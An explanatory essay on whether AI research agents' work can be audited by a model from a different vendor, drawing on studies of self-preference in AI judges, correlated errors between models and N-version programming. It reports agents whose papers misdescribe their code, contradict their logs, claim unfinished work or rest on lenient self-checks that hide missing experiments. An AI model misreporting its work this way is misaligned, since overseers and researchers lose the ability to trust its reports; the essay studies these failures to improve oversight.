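# Auditing AI research agents with a model from a different developer

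## What is being audited, and why a second developer's model is proposed

In an autonomous research pipeline, AI agents plan a study, run it and write it up with little human help. An agent is a large language model that can also take actions, such as writing and running code, searching the web and keeping files. These pipelines can produce papers faster than people can read them, so some researchers and companies have begun using another AI model to check the work, and choosing one that a different company trained. They hope this model will be neither too lenient nor prone to the same mistakes.

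How much autonomy a system needs to count as an autonomous research agent is partly a matter of definition. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) include any system that chooses the next step itself in at least one stage of the research. This definition can cover a program that only generates hypotheses, but not a chatbot that a scientist prompts at every turn.

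Some systems now carry out a whole research project, from choosing the question to writing the paper. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes one in which a person sets the area in a sentence or two (societal problems that open data can help with) and then stays out of the research. The research agent, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, writes at least twelve candidate questions and drops those that fail a list of checks, such as questions whose answer follows from the definitions. It looks for earlier work on the best five, runs short feasibility tests on the best three, sends all five to a second model for criticism and picks one. It then files a plan, runs the experiments on a laptop and writes the paper. It has twelve hours for all of this. A reviewing model then re-runs the study from its records, and the research agent has two hours to revise. All five reported runs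 produced a revised paper.

An AI research agent's work reaches a checker in *increments*, each typically made up of some code, the results it produced and a claim about them. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple, real case. An agent had set out to improve a method for estimating how much a treatment helps each individual. Its code ran an evaluation on a standard dataset, and the results showed the error falling from 0.1829 to 0.1539. In its report, the agent credited the gain to combining several models and to a new input, each person's propensity (the estimated probability that the person received the treatment). But the code used a different technique, built on a single model that takes the treatment itself as an additional input. The program ran without trouble, and someone who read only the report would have had no reason to doubt it.

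The *producer* is the agent that does the research (also called the generator or executor in papers), and the *auditor* is the agent that checks the research and reports or rules on it. A *vendor* is the company that trained a model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, not a firm that only resells access to it. A *model family* is a group of models from one vendor that share a line of development, so Claude models form one family and GPT models another. If a GPT model had written the treatment-effect code above, a cross-vendor audit would use a Claude or Gemini model to check it. The term "AI auditing" often refers instead to people from outside an AI company inspecting its models and safety practices.

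### Papers that look finished

The treatment-effect case is one of many. It comes from AutoSOTA, a project that has released 188 repositories of agent-run machine-learning research. Shen and colleagues excluded 92 because the report, code or data was missing, and audited the other 96 by hand, with Claude models suggesting possible faults for the human authors to confirm. They found at least one fault in 28 repositories, most often a method that differed substantially from its description or test data that had leaked into training. Re-running the code would not have exposed all of these faults, since eight of the 33 repositories whose reported numbers were reproduced also had one.

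The record is much worse on harder problems. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted each of the 15 resulting problems. An AI judge compared every paper with its code and logs, and 114 of the 135 papers failed on integrity. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed. Only two presented hard-coded figures as computed results. The pass mark is strict, since a paper fails if it misses a single item, but lowering it to nine items in ten would let only ten more papers pass.

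The judge in that benchmark, GPT-6 Astra, was also the most successful author, with 11 of its 15 papers passing. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again by the same rubric. It ranked the vendors' agents in the same order as the first judge but passed twice as many papers. I would not rely on a ranking from 30 papers, and the software around the judge changed along with the model. Still, the failure rate clearly depends to some extent on the judge.

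In the same re-analysis, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported claims gave a number that appeared in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. For example, one paper reports a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match is a configuration setting. A script that only searched the files for each reported number would have accepted between 87% and 95% of such misattributions. An auditor therefore has to establish which run a number came from, and can't do that from the manuscript alone.

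Reviewers who see only the manuscript overrate the work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes ResearchArena, a test in which coding agents carried out the full research cycle. Automated reviewers who read only the text rated the best agent's papers level with the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviews that included the underlying files, and human reviews of the reviews, showed that this rating was inflated. In *ARIS*, Yang, Li and Li (2026) call the general danger "plausible unsupported success".

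Agents rarely catch these problems in their own work. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical function at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then built a completion check from the script's list instead of the plan. The check showed 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned experiments were missing, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews. A fresh reviewer given the plan could have spotted the gap, even one trained by the same company.

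### Who does the checking now

Many pipelines already include a reviewer, usually one that their designers chose and run. The AI Scientist, an early system to go from idea to manuscript, has an automated reviewer built on OpenAI's o4-mini; according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), it receives the paper and a conference's reviewing guidelines and returns scores. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, whenever an agent stopped, the software relaunched it, up to five times, to judge whether its own submission was complete. Fujimura's system uses reviewers from two developers: gpt-6-astra, from the same vendor as the producer, criticises the candidate questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reviews the draft.

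Yang and colleagues write that many research agents use the same or a closely related model family for both the research and its review. Dong and Chen (2026), who propose cross-vendor auditing in *CrossAudit*, say much the same of the systems they examined, and add that they picked those systems themselves. Both groups argue for using different families, and neither offers a systematic count. They may well be right that same-family review is common, but their evidence doesn't support a percentage.

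*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) covers 248,641 pull requests, or proposed changes to a code base, that one AI product wrote and at least one AI product reviewed. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, about 84%. A different product reviewed 45,269, including 4,773 that had both kinds of review.

The 84% figure is easy to overinterpret. Only 8.8% of the study's initial 2.83 million agent-written pull requests had any detectable AI review. In 166,442 of the same-product cases, GitHub's Copilot reviewed its own pull requests. Without the pull requests that Copilot wrote, the split is close to even, with roughly 41,700 same-product cases and 37,750 cross-product cases. Only ten of the 2,052 cases for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were same-product.

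Selvanayagam and Ghaleb classify tools by product, not by vendor or model. They count Google's Jules and Google's Gemini Code Assist as two products, and they note that one product may run several underlying models. Copilot reviewing Copilot could therefore involve two models, conceivably from two vendors. The study also lacks data on human reviews of the same changes. It does establish that same-product review happens on a large scale in public code, probably in part because the reviewer comes bundled with the tool. It contains no research papers, so we cannot tell from it how often a research agent's experiments go to a reviewer from the same model family.

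### The argument for a second vendor

The case for cross-vendor auditing rests on five premises:

1. People cannot check all the output.
2. A reviewer from the producer's family favours its work.
3. Such a reviewer also misses the producer's errors.
4. Another vendor's model does both less.
5. Its verdicts are good enough to act on.

The shortage of human attention is the easiest of these to believe. On the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 1.3 hours per run, while tracing a few hundred numbers from 18 papers was a research project in itself. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that once agents can draft thousands of papers cheaply, trust and auditability become the bottleneck. Software may again show where this leads. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, among agent-written pull requests that received any review, agents alone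 reviewed 57.63%, humans alone reviewed 8.08%, and both reviewed the rest.

Those figures record what people do, which doesn't establish what they cannot do. A laboratory could have its staff check a random sample, or only the results it means to publish. A more modest version of the argument still holds, because it requires only that some work will otherwise go forward without anyone having opened the code. A second, less often noticed difficulty is that an AI auditor is no better off than a human one when the records needed to reproduce a run are missing. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% release their code but only 38% release the necessary random seeds or execution traces.

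Favouring the work and missing its errors are separate failures, as the treatment-effect increment illustrates. If the auditor notices that the code never uses propensities but passes the increment because it resembles what the auditor would have written, that is *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, extended here to the outputs of related models. If the auditor misreads the code as propensity augmentation, just as the producer did, that is a *shared error*. Hiding the author's identity might help with self-preference but would not help with shared errors. Dong and Chen treat self-preference as documented, but call it a conjecture that models trained alike share blind spots.

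Either of the last two premises can also hold without the other. An auditor from another vendor might be less partial and less prone to the producer's particular mistakes, yet judge research too poorly for its verdicts to be worth following. It would then approve unsound increments because of its own errors, or block sound ones. Conversely, a model from the producer's own family might already return verdicts that people could act on, if it were given a fresh start, the full records and strict instructions. A second vendor's model would then be worth adding only if it caught problems that the first one missed.

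## Do models favour their own work?

A reviewing model may rate its own work highly for three reasons. The work may be better than the alternatives. The model may recognise the work as its own. Or the work may resemble what the model would write, and so seem right whether or not the model recognises it. Preferring better work is good judgement, so only the other two reasons count as self-preference.

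If the bias comes from a model recognising its own work, any model except the producer can be the auditor, including another one from the same vendor. But a model may instead favour any work that resembles its own. The auditor then has to write and reason differently from the producer, and another company's model may or may not differ enough.

### Recognising one's own text

Dong and Chen base this premise on an experiment in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles from two datasets. Each model was then given one of its own summaries beside a summary of the same article by another model or a person, and asked either which was better or which was its own. The prompt did not identify the source of the other summary. The researchers asked each question twice, with the order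 of the summaries swapped. This was necessary because GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models also tended to prefer their own summaries. The test included no human ratings of quality, but comparing the models' estimates can still reveal bias. If GPT-4 gives its summary a 60% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, GPT-3.5 should give its own a 40% chance if both are unbiased. For each pair of models, the two estimates added up to more than 100%, so at least one model in each pair was overrating itself.

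To test whether recognition causes the preference, Panickssery and colleagues changed how well models recognised their own summaries. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles until each identified its own summaries more than 90% of the time. They also fine-tuned copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or counting their vowels. Across these versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better writing doesn't explain this, because evaluators slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those of the fine-tuned ones.

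A final test labelled each summary with a source, sometimes with the labels swapped. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The labels made no clear difference on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on either dataset.

Dong and Chen take these experiments as evidence that recognition causes the inflated ratings. Panickssery and colleagues also favour that explanation, but write that the correlation alone does not prove it. Whether or not recognition is the cause, the label test is a good reason to remove the producer's name from whatever the auditor reads.

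### Deserved preference and poor judging

A summary has no answer key, so it is hard to say how much of the models' preference for their own summaries was justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with correct answers: mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programs. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When exactly one of the two answers was right and the largest judges chose their own, they were correct about 95% to 97% of the time in mathematics and between 81% and 89% of the time on the other two tasks.

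Those percentages make the judges look somewhat better than they are. Several of the seven rivals were small models, so a strong judge's answer was usually right, and a judge that always chose its own answer would also have scored well. The cases where the judge's answer was wrong and its rival's was right are more informative. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate model tested, still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on the knowledge questions. Larger models had fewer of these cases, but were more likely to choose their own wrong answer in them.

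Even this needn't be favouritism. A model that got a problem wrong is less able to tell which answer is right, no matter who wrote the wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the question and the better answer but replacing the judge's own inferior answer with one from another model. If the judge chooses the substitute just as often, authorship made no difference. Self-preference is the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer minus the probability that it votes for the other model's.

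Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, over 37,448 comparisons, and most of the effect disappeared. About half of the results remained statistically significant, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. On the knowledge questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than it chose another model's wrong answer. Some larger models were still biased. Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answer 65.4% of the time on the same questions, 23.3 points above the control.

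The re-examination included the 2024 summaries. GPT-4 chose its own weaker summaries less often than other models' weaker summaries, by 17.8 points on one dataset and 22.8 on the other. The samples were small (59 and 104 cases), and GPT-5 decided which summaries were weaker. The fine-tuning result still stands because this test did not examine it, but GPT-4's apparent favouritism on the summaries now looks more like poor judging.

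Dong and Chen cite this work as an "identity-blind" retest after which about half of the cases remain. That is a little misleading, because the judges in the study by Chen and colleagues also did not know who had written what. The new element is the substituted answer, which changes what to expect from a second vendor. If a judge accepts wrong answers from anyone because it cannot solve the problem, a model from another company helps only if it can solve it.

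It is unclear whether asking the judge to reason before giving a verdict would help. Chen and colleagues found that written-out reasoning substantially reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, using the stricter control, found inconsistent effects, and some Qwen models became more biased.

### Favouring similar models

If the substitute answer in the swap comes from a model that resembles the judge, that answer may also benefit from the resemblance, and the subtraction then hides part of the effect. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied resemblance directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions and had nine judges mark the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. They measured each judge's similarity to each model separately, using the overlap in their answers to multiple-choice versions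 of the questions.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of this is legitimate, since strong judges resemble strong models, which deserve good marks. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the model under review, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%.

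This is why a change of vendor reduces the bias without removing it. The company name is only a rough guide to how similar two models are. Replacing a Qwen auditor with a Llama auditor will usually make the auditor less similar to the producer, which reduces the extra marks but doesn't eliminate them. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a catalogue of problems with AI judges, suggests reserving one model family purely for evaluation, but warns that the bias may persist because different models learn from overlapping text. Dong and Chen accept this limit, and describe preference driven by similarity as "reduced, not eliminated" under their own rule.

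It is less clear that Goel and colleagues found a preference, because their judges had to rely on their own knowledge. A judge that would get a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer correct, and similar models are more likely to give that answer. The extra marks could therefore come from shared errors instead of leniency towards a familiar style. Either explanation is a reason to choose an auditor that is less similar to the model being audited.

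### Preference for the family

Requiring an auditor from a different developer raises the question of whether models favour other models from the same developer, since a second model from the same developer would be enough to stop a model from grading its own output. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters*, using two sizes of model from each of four openly available families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). No judge rated its own text. The judges compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, and made 9,312 judgements in total.

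The obvious way to measure favouritism is to ask whether the Qwen judge supports Qwen more than it supports the other families. This goes wrong when Qwen's answers really are better. By that measure Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi, the weakest family, almost perfectly fair. Awuni and colleagues instead held the author fixed and changed the judge. If $P(j,f)$ is the average support that judge $j$ gives to answers from family $f$, the extra support from a family's own judge is

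$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

The Yi judge gave Yi's answers an average support of 0.497, about 7.6 points more than the 0.421 they received from the other three judges. All four model families received extra support from their own family's judge, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Adding human ratings of the answers did not reduce the effect, though the two human raters agreed on only two thirds of the items.

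Familiarity seems to explain a good part of the family effect. A language model assigns a probability to every word fragment it reads, and text from the judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per fragment, as text from other families. When the researchers added this predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. They describe this only as an association. A general measure of similarity in meaning and style had no predictive power.

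Smaller results also suggest that models favour related models. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large Gemma and Llama judges favoured feedback from smaller models in their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, nine of the 12 pairings among Qwen-based models showed a preference.

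There is less evidence about agents. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) used four models as judges to score customer-service agents on how they handled complaints over several turns. Every judge favoured agents from its own model family the most, though GPT-5 did so by the smallest margin. The judges also favoured or disfavoured particular outside families, so a model from a different developer can also be biased.

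The nearest evidence for research agents concerns which experiments models prefer. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six recent models a new paper on language processing and asked each to propose five small experiments and rank them before any had run. Models that did not know who had made the proposals then ranked the same five. The proposer's ranking agreed more with rankings by models from its own provider than with rankings by models from other providers. This suggests that models from one company share a sense of which experiments are worth doing, since favouritism can't explain the agreement when all five experiments had the same author. An auditor that shares the producer's priorities may be slow to object to them.

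### An auditor from the same vendor, a generation apart

A vendor's older model could audit work produced by its newest one. Fujimura's system comes close to this when gpt-6-astra criticises gpt-6.1-sol's research questions. Dong and Chen's proposed protocol would rule out this arrangement because it requires the auditor to come from a different model family. The first reason they give is that the rule stops a model from ever judging its own output. Using an older model from the same family would also prevent that, so the objection to it has to rest on its resemblance to the newer model.

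Models' ability to recognise their own work gives little reason to choose an auditor from a different developer over a different model from the same developer. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 was no better at telling its summaries from Llama 2's than from those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. This surprised Panickssery and colleagues, who had expected recognition to improve as the other model became less similar.

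*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this case. Nine models, including three generations of Claude and two of GPT, each judged answers from all nine. Three trained people also rated each of the 5,364 answers. The researchers predicted each judge's score from the human score and the judge's general leniency, with one added term for the judge's own answers and another for answers from the rest of its family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored both their own and their relatives' answers too highly. The two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards their own answers, and the smaller Llama model scored its own too low.

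So family preference can survive a change of generation. The analysis can't show how quickly it fades, because it estimates a single term for each family, whether the related models are one generation apart or two. These models are also old, and the results differ so much between them that today's models may not follow the same pattern.

It is reasonable to treat an older model from the same developer as a partial safeguard. It is a better reviewer than the model that produced the work, but a worse one than an equally capable model from another developer. A strong model from the same developer may well be a better reviewer than a weak one from elsewhere. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that a panel of judges from five families was less biased than its members, mainly because it included good judges and to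 a lesser extent because the families differed.

### When the auditor checks facts against files

Much of the evidence so far comes from judges choosing between two texts, while an auditor normally applies a rule to a single increment. This should reduce self-preference, because Pombal and colleagues found significantly more of it when a judge compared two outputs than when it scored one or checked it against a list of criteria.

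They also tested judges on criteria that a program can verify, which is much closer to auditing. In one benchmark the criteria were simple instructions, such as using no commas. In the other, each criterion was whether a piece of code would pass a particular test. The researchers measured how often a judge marked a failed criterion as passed. They divided the rate for the judge's own output by the rate for output from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

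For the simple instructions, the 12 judges' ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were significantly above 1. For code, eight were significantly above 1. The code ratios were about 1.7 and 1.8 for the two Claude models, 6 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. Pombal and colleagues report similar results for output from related models.

The ratio for GPT-5 may overstate its bias. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code criteria correctly, and a ratio between two small error rates can be very large even when the difference between them is small. A model that programs well also tends to fail the harder tests, where any judge would find it difficult to see a fault. Pombal and colleagues say the bias persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratio is not adjusted for it.

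The gap between the two benchmarks probably reflects the kind of work the judge had to do. It is easy to see whether a text contains a comma, but to tell whether code passes a test without running it, a judge has to work through the code and may make the same mistakes as its author. This is an inference from two benchmarks, and the uncertainty for GPT-5 on the simple instructions is wide enough that it could still have a sizeable bias there.

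An audit contains both kinds of question. In the treatment-effect study, the auditor could look up whether the results file contains an error of 0.1539. Deciding whether the code implements the method in the report takes interpretation, and deciding whether a mismatch is serious enough to block the increment takes judgement. Self-preference is less likely to affect the lookup than the other two. Audit rules also mostly describe faults, and on a set of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria that describe a fault than on those that describe a merit.

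The premise is therefore weakest for an auditor that can open the files and run the code. The re-grading of Lee and colleagues' benchmark by Alfaqeeh and colleagues offers a small check on this. GPT-6 Astra did not drop in the ranking when Claude Opus 5.5 took over as judge, which suggests that it had not heavily favoured its own papers.

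## How often producer and auditor miss the same mistake

An auditor with no bias towards the producer's work will still pass a faulty increment if it cannot detect the fault. Two auditors may have the same average miss rate, but one that misses mistakes the producer rarely makes does little harm, while one that misses the producer's usual mistakes is close to useless.

### Why the average miss rate is not enough

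Let $p(x)$ be the chance that the producer makes an error on task $x$, and $m(x)$ the chance that the auditor misses that error. The chance that the task ends with an undetected error is then $p(x)\,m(x)$. Averaging over all tasks gives the share of the work that leaves the pipeline with an undetected error, and the definition of covariance splits that share into two parts:

$$E[p\,m] = E[p]\,E[m] + \mathrm{Cov}(p,m)$$

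The rate at which errors escape the audit is the average error rate times the average miss rate, plus the covariance between the two rates across tasks. If the auditor's misses were unrelated to where the producer errs, the covariance would be zero. When the auditor misses more on the tasks where the producer errs more, the covariance is positive and more errors escape than the two averages suggest; when it misses less on those tasks, the covariance is negative and fewer escape.

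Suppose that 80% of the tasks are easy and 20% are hard, and that the producer errs on 5% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. It then errs on 14% of all tasks. The table compares an auditor related to the producer, an unrelated one, and a hypothetical one whose misses do not depend on difficulty.

| Auditor | Errors missed on easy tasks | Errors missed on hard tasks | Miss rate averaged over tasks | Work with an undetected error | Share of the producer's errors missed |
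|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 10% | 70% | 22% | 7.4% | 53% |
| Unrelated | 20% | 30% | 22% | 3.8% | 27% |
| Misses independent of difficulty | 22% | 22% | 22% | 3.1% | 22% |

Of the two real auditors, the related one is better on easy tasks, which make up four fifths of the total. It does badly because most of the producer's errors are on the hard tasks, where this auditor is weaker. In a test with errors planted evenly across the tasks, each auditor would miss 22%, so they would seem equally good. On the errors this producer really makes, the related auditor misses about twice as many as the other.

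In this example, the unrelated auditor could miss almost twice as many errors on every task (39% on easy tasks and 58% on hard ones) before it let through as many as the related one. But the example assumes that the unrelated auditor does only slightly worse on hard tasks than on easy ones. If it missed 15% of errors on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, its average miss rate would still be 22%, but undetected errors would make up 5.6% of the work. The benefit of a second vendor therefore depends on whether its models do badly on different tasks from the first vendor's.

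The miss rate $m(x)$ also depends on the producer as well as the auditor, because it is measured on the errors that this producer makes. If both models make the same mistake about a statistical test, the auditor will miss that error on easy and hard tasks alike. A new auditor can therefore help by missing fewer errors across all tasks, as well as by missing errors on different tasks.

### Programs written twice

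Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and describes a revival of interest now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. The method was appealing because the versions were assumed to fail independently. Two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would then fail together on one input in a million.

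*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further tests and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million.

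Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Had the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Working at different universities did little to prevent programmers from making the same mistakes. One Virginia program failed 323 of the million tests, and one Irvine program also failed all 323. In the preliminary analysis, every fault that several programs shared appeared in programs from both universities.

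About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One of these shared faults was a geometry mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by treating one of them as the corner of an angle and testing whether the angle is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. They made the same reasoning error without copying each other, and the specification did not cause it.

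Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations for why different programs shared so many faults. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Alternatively, compilers and tests may catch the faults peculiar to one program but miss those caused by misconceptions that many people share. The second explanation also applies to research agents, because a producer that runs its code and rereads its report will remove many careless slips before the auditor sees the work. The errors that remain are more likely to be ones that a similar model would also overlook.

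Supporters of N-version programming criticized the result enough that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their claim was narrower than its reputation suggests. They had tested one small problem with student programmers, and they wrote that N-version programming might still work, but less well than it would if the versions failed independently.

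*Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), reports that Knight and Leveson also worked out how systems of three programs with a majority vote would have performed. On average, these systems were about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some were considerably less reliable than the best single programs. Likewise, even if using a different developer's model as auditor helps on average, it may not help for a particular pair of models.

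### Difficulty that everyone shares

How can people who never communicate produce programs that fail together? Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, gave a mathematical answer. They imagined drawing a program at random from all the programs that people might write for a specification. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that such a program fails on input $x$, which is a measure of how difficult that input is. Two programs drawn separately both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

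$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

This is the formula for undetected errors with $\theta$ in place of both $p$ and $m$, since the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So even perfect isolation between the teams does not make their programs fail independently. When one program fails, the input was probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too.

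Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a model that has five possible inputs, one of which is easy and makes up 99% of use. A single program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time. In the model they do so 0.37% of the time, over a hundred times as often. The second program still succeeds in about a third of the cases where the first fails, so it is useful, but far less than it would be if failures were independent.

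*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) considers teams that use different programming languages or testing methods, and so may find different inputs difficult. Each team then has its own difficulty function, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and $\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$ replaces the variance in the formula. This covariance can be small, or even negative if each team does well on the inputs where the other does badly. Littlewood and Miller concluded that deliberately using different methods lowers the chance that several versions fail at once.

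In auditing, a fresh copy of the producer's model is like another program from the same population, so the variance formula applies and the same tasks are hard for both. Using another vendor's model brings the benefit that Littlewood and Miller describe only if that vendor's methods have made different tasks hard for it. Being from a different vendor doesn't establish this, just as being from a different university didn't in 1986.

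These models had limited practical use for software because, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out, the size of the problem depends on a variance that is difficult to estimate. An engineer would need many independently written programs to measure how hard one input is, and nobody pays for that many. This obstacle is much smaller for language models, because hundreds of them have already answered the same questions.

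### Two models, one wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The data came from two public collections of model answers. One, from the company Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. Good models agree mostly because they are right, so the researchers kept only the questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly.

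When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

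Some of the agreement beyond what random picking would produce comes from the questions. A well-written question includes a tempting wrong option, and an option that tempts one model will tempt others, and probably many people too. Comparing pairs of models is more useful for choosing an auditor, because all the pairs answered the same questions.

Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistake, but not by a large margin. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm data, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 2.2 percentage points more often than two models from different companies. In the Hugging Face data, the difference was 6.6 points, plus another 7.6 if the models also shared a base architecture. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, sharing a company had no statistically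 clear effect on how similar the models' errors were.

More accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often. On Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models do. The fitted statistical model predicts that two strong models from different companies will give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, compared with 62% for two average models from one company. On Hugging Face, two average models that share a company and architecture would agree more often than two strong models that share neither, because the shared company and architecture together add 14 points and high accuracy in both models adds only 5.

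This evidence only weakly supports the fourth premise, that another vendor's model shares fewer of the producer's errors. Changing the vendor reduces the overlap on both sets of questions, but a laboratory that wants a competent auditor will pick a strong model, and the remaining mistakes of strong models coincide most. Because strong models also make fewer mistakes, higher agreement does not mean that more errors escape in total, but a second strong model offers less protection against the errors that are left.

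Goel and colleagues reached a similar result with a more refined measure, which they also used to find that judges give higher marks to similar models. It builds on a standard index that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. That index counts two different wrong answers as agreement. It also ignores confidence, so it treats a model that narrowly prefers option A as the opposite of one that narrowly prefers option B.

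Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. For a set $D$ of questions, where question $x$ has the options $O(x)$, the observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ \sum_{o\in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

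The agreement to expect by chance depends on $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, the average probabilities that the two models put on the correct option. It assumes that each model spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the wrong options:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

CAPA is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that is possible beyond chance:

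$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more often than two independent models of the same accuracy would, and the maximum is 1. Two fully confident models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them by chance, mainly because both are usually right. If they actually agree on 78%, their CAPA is about 0.37, much lower than the raw agreement suggests.

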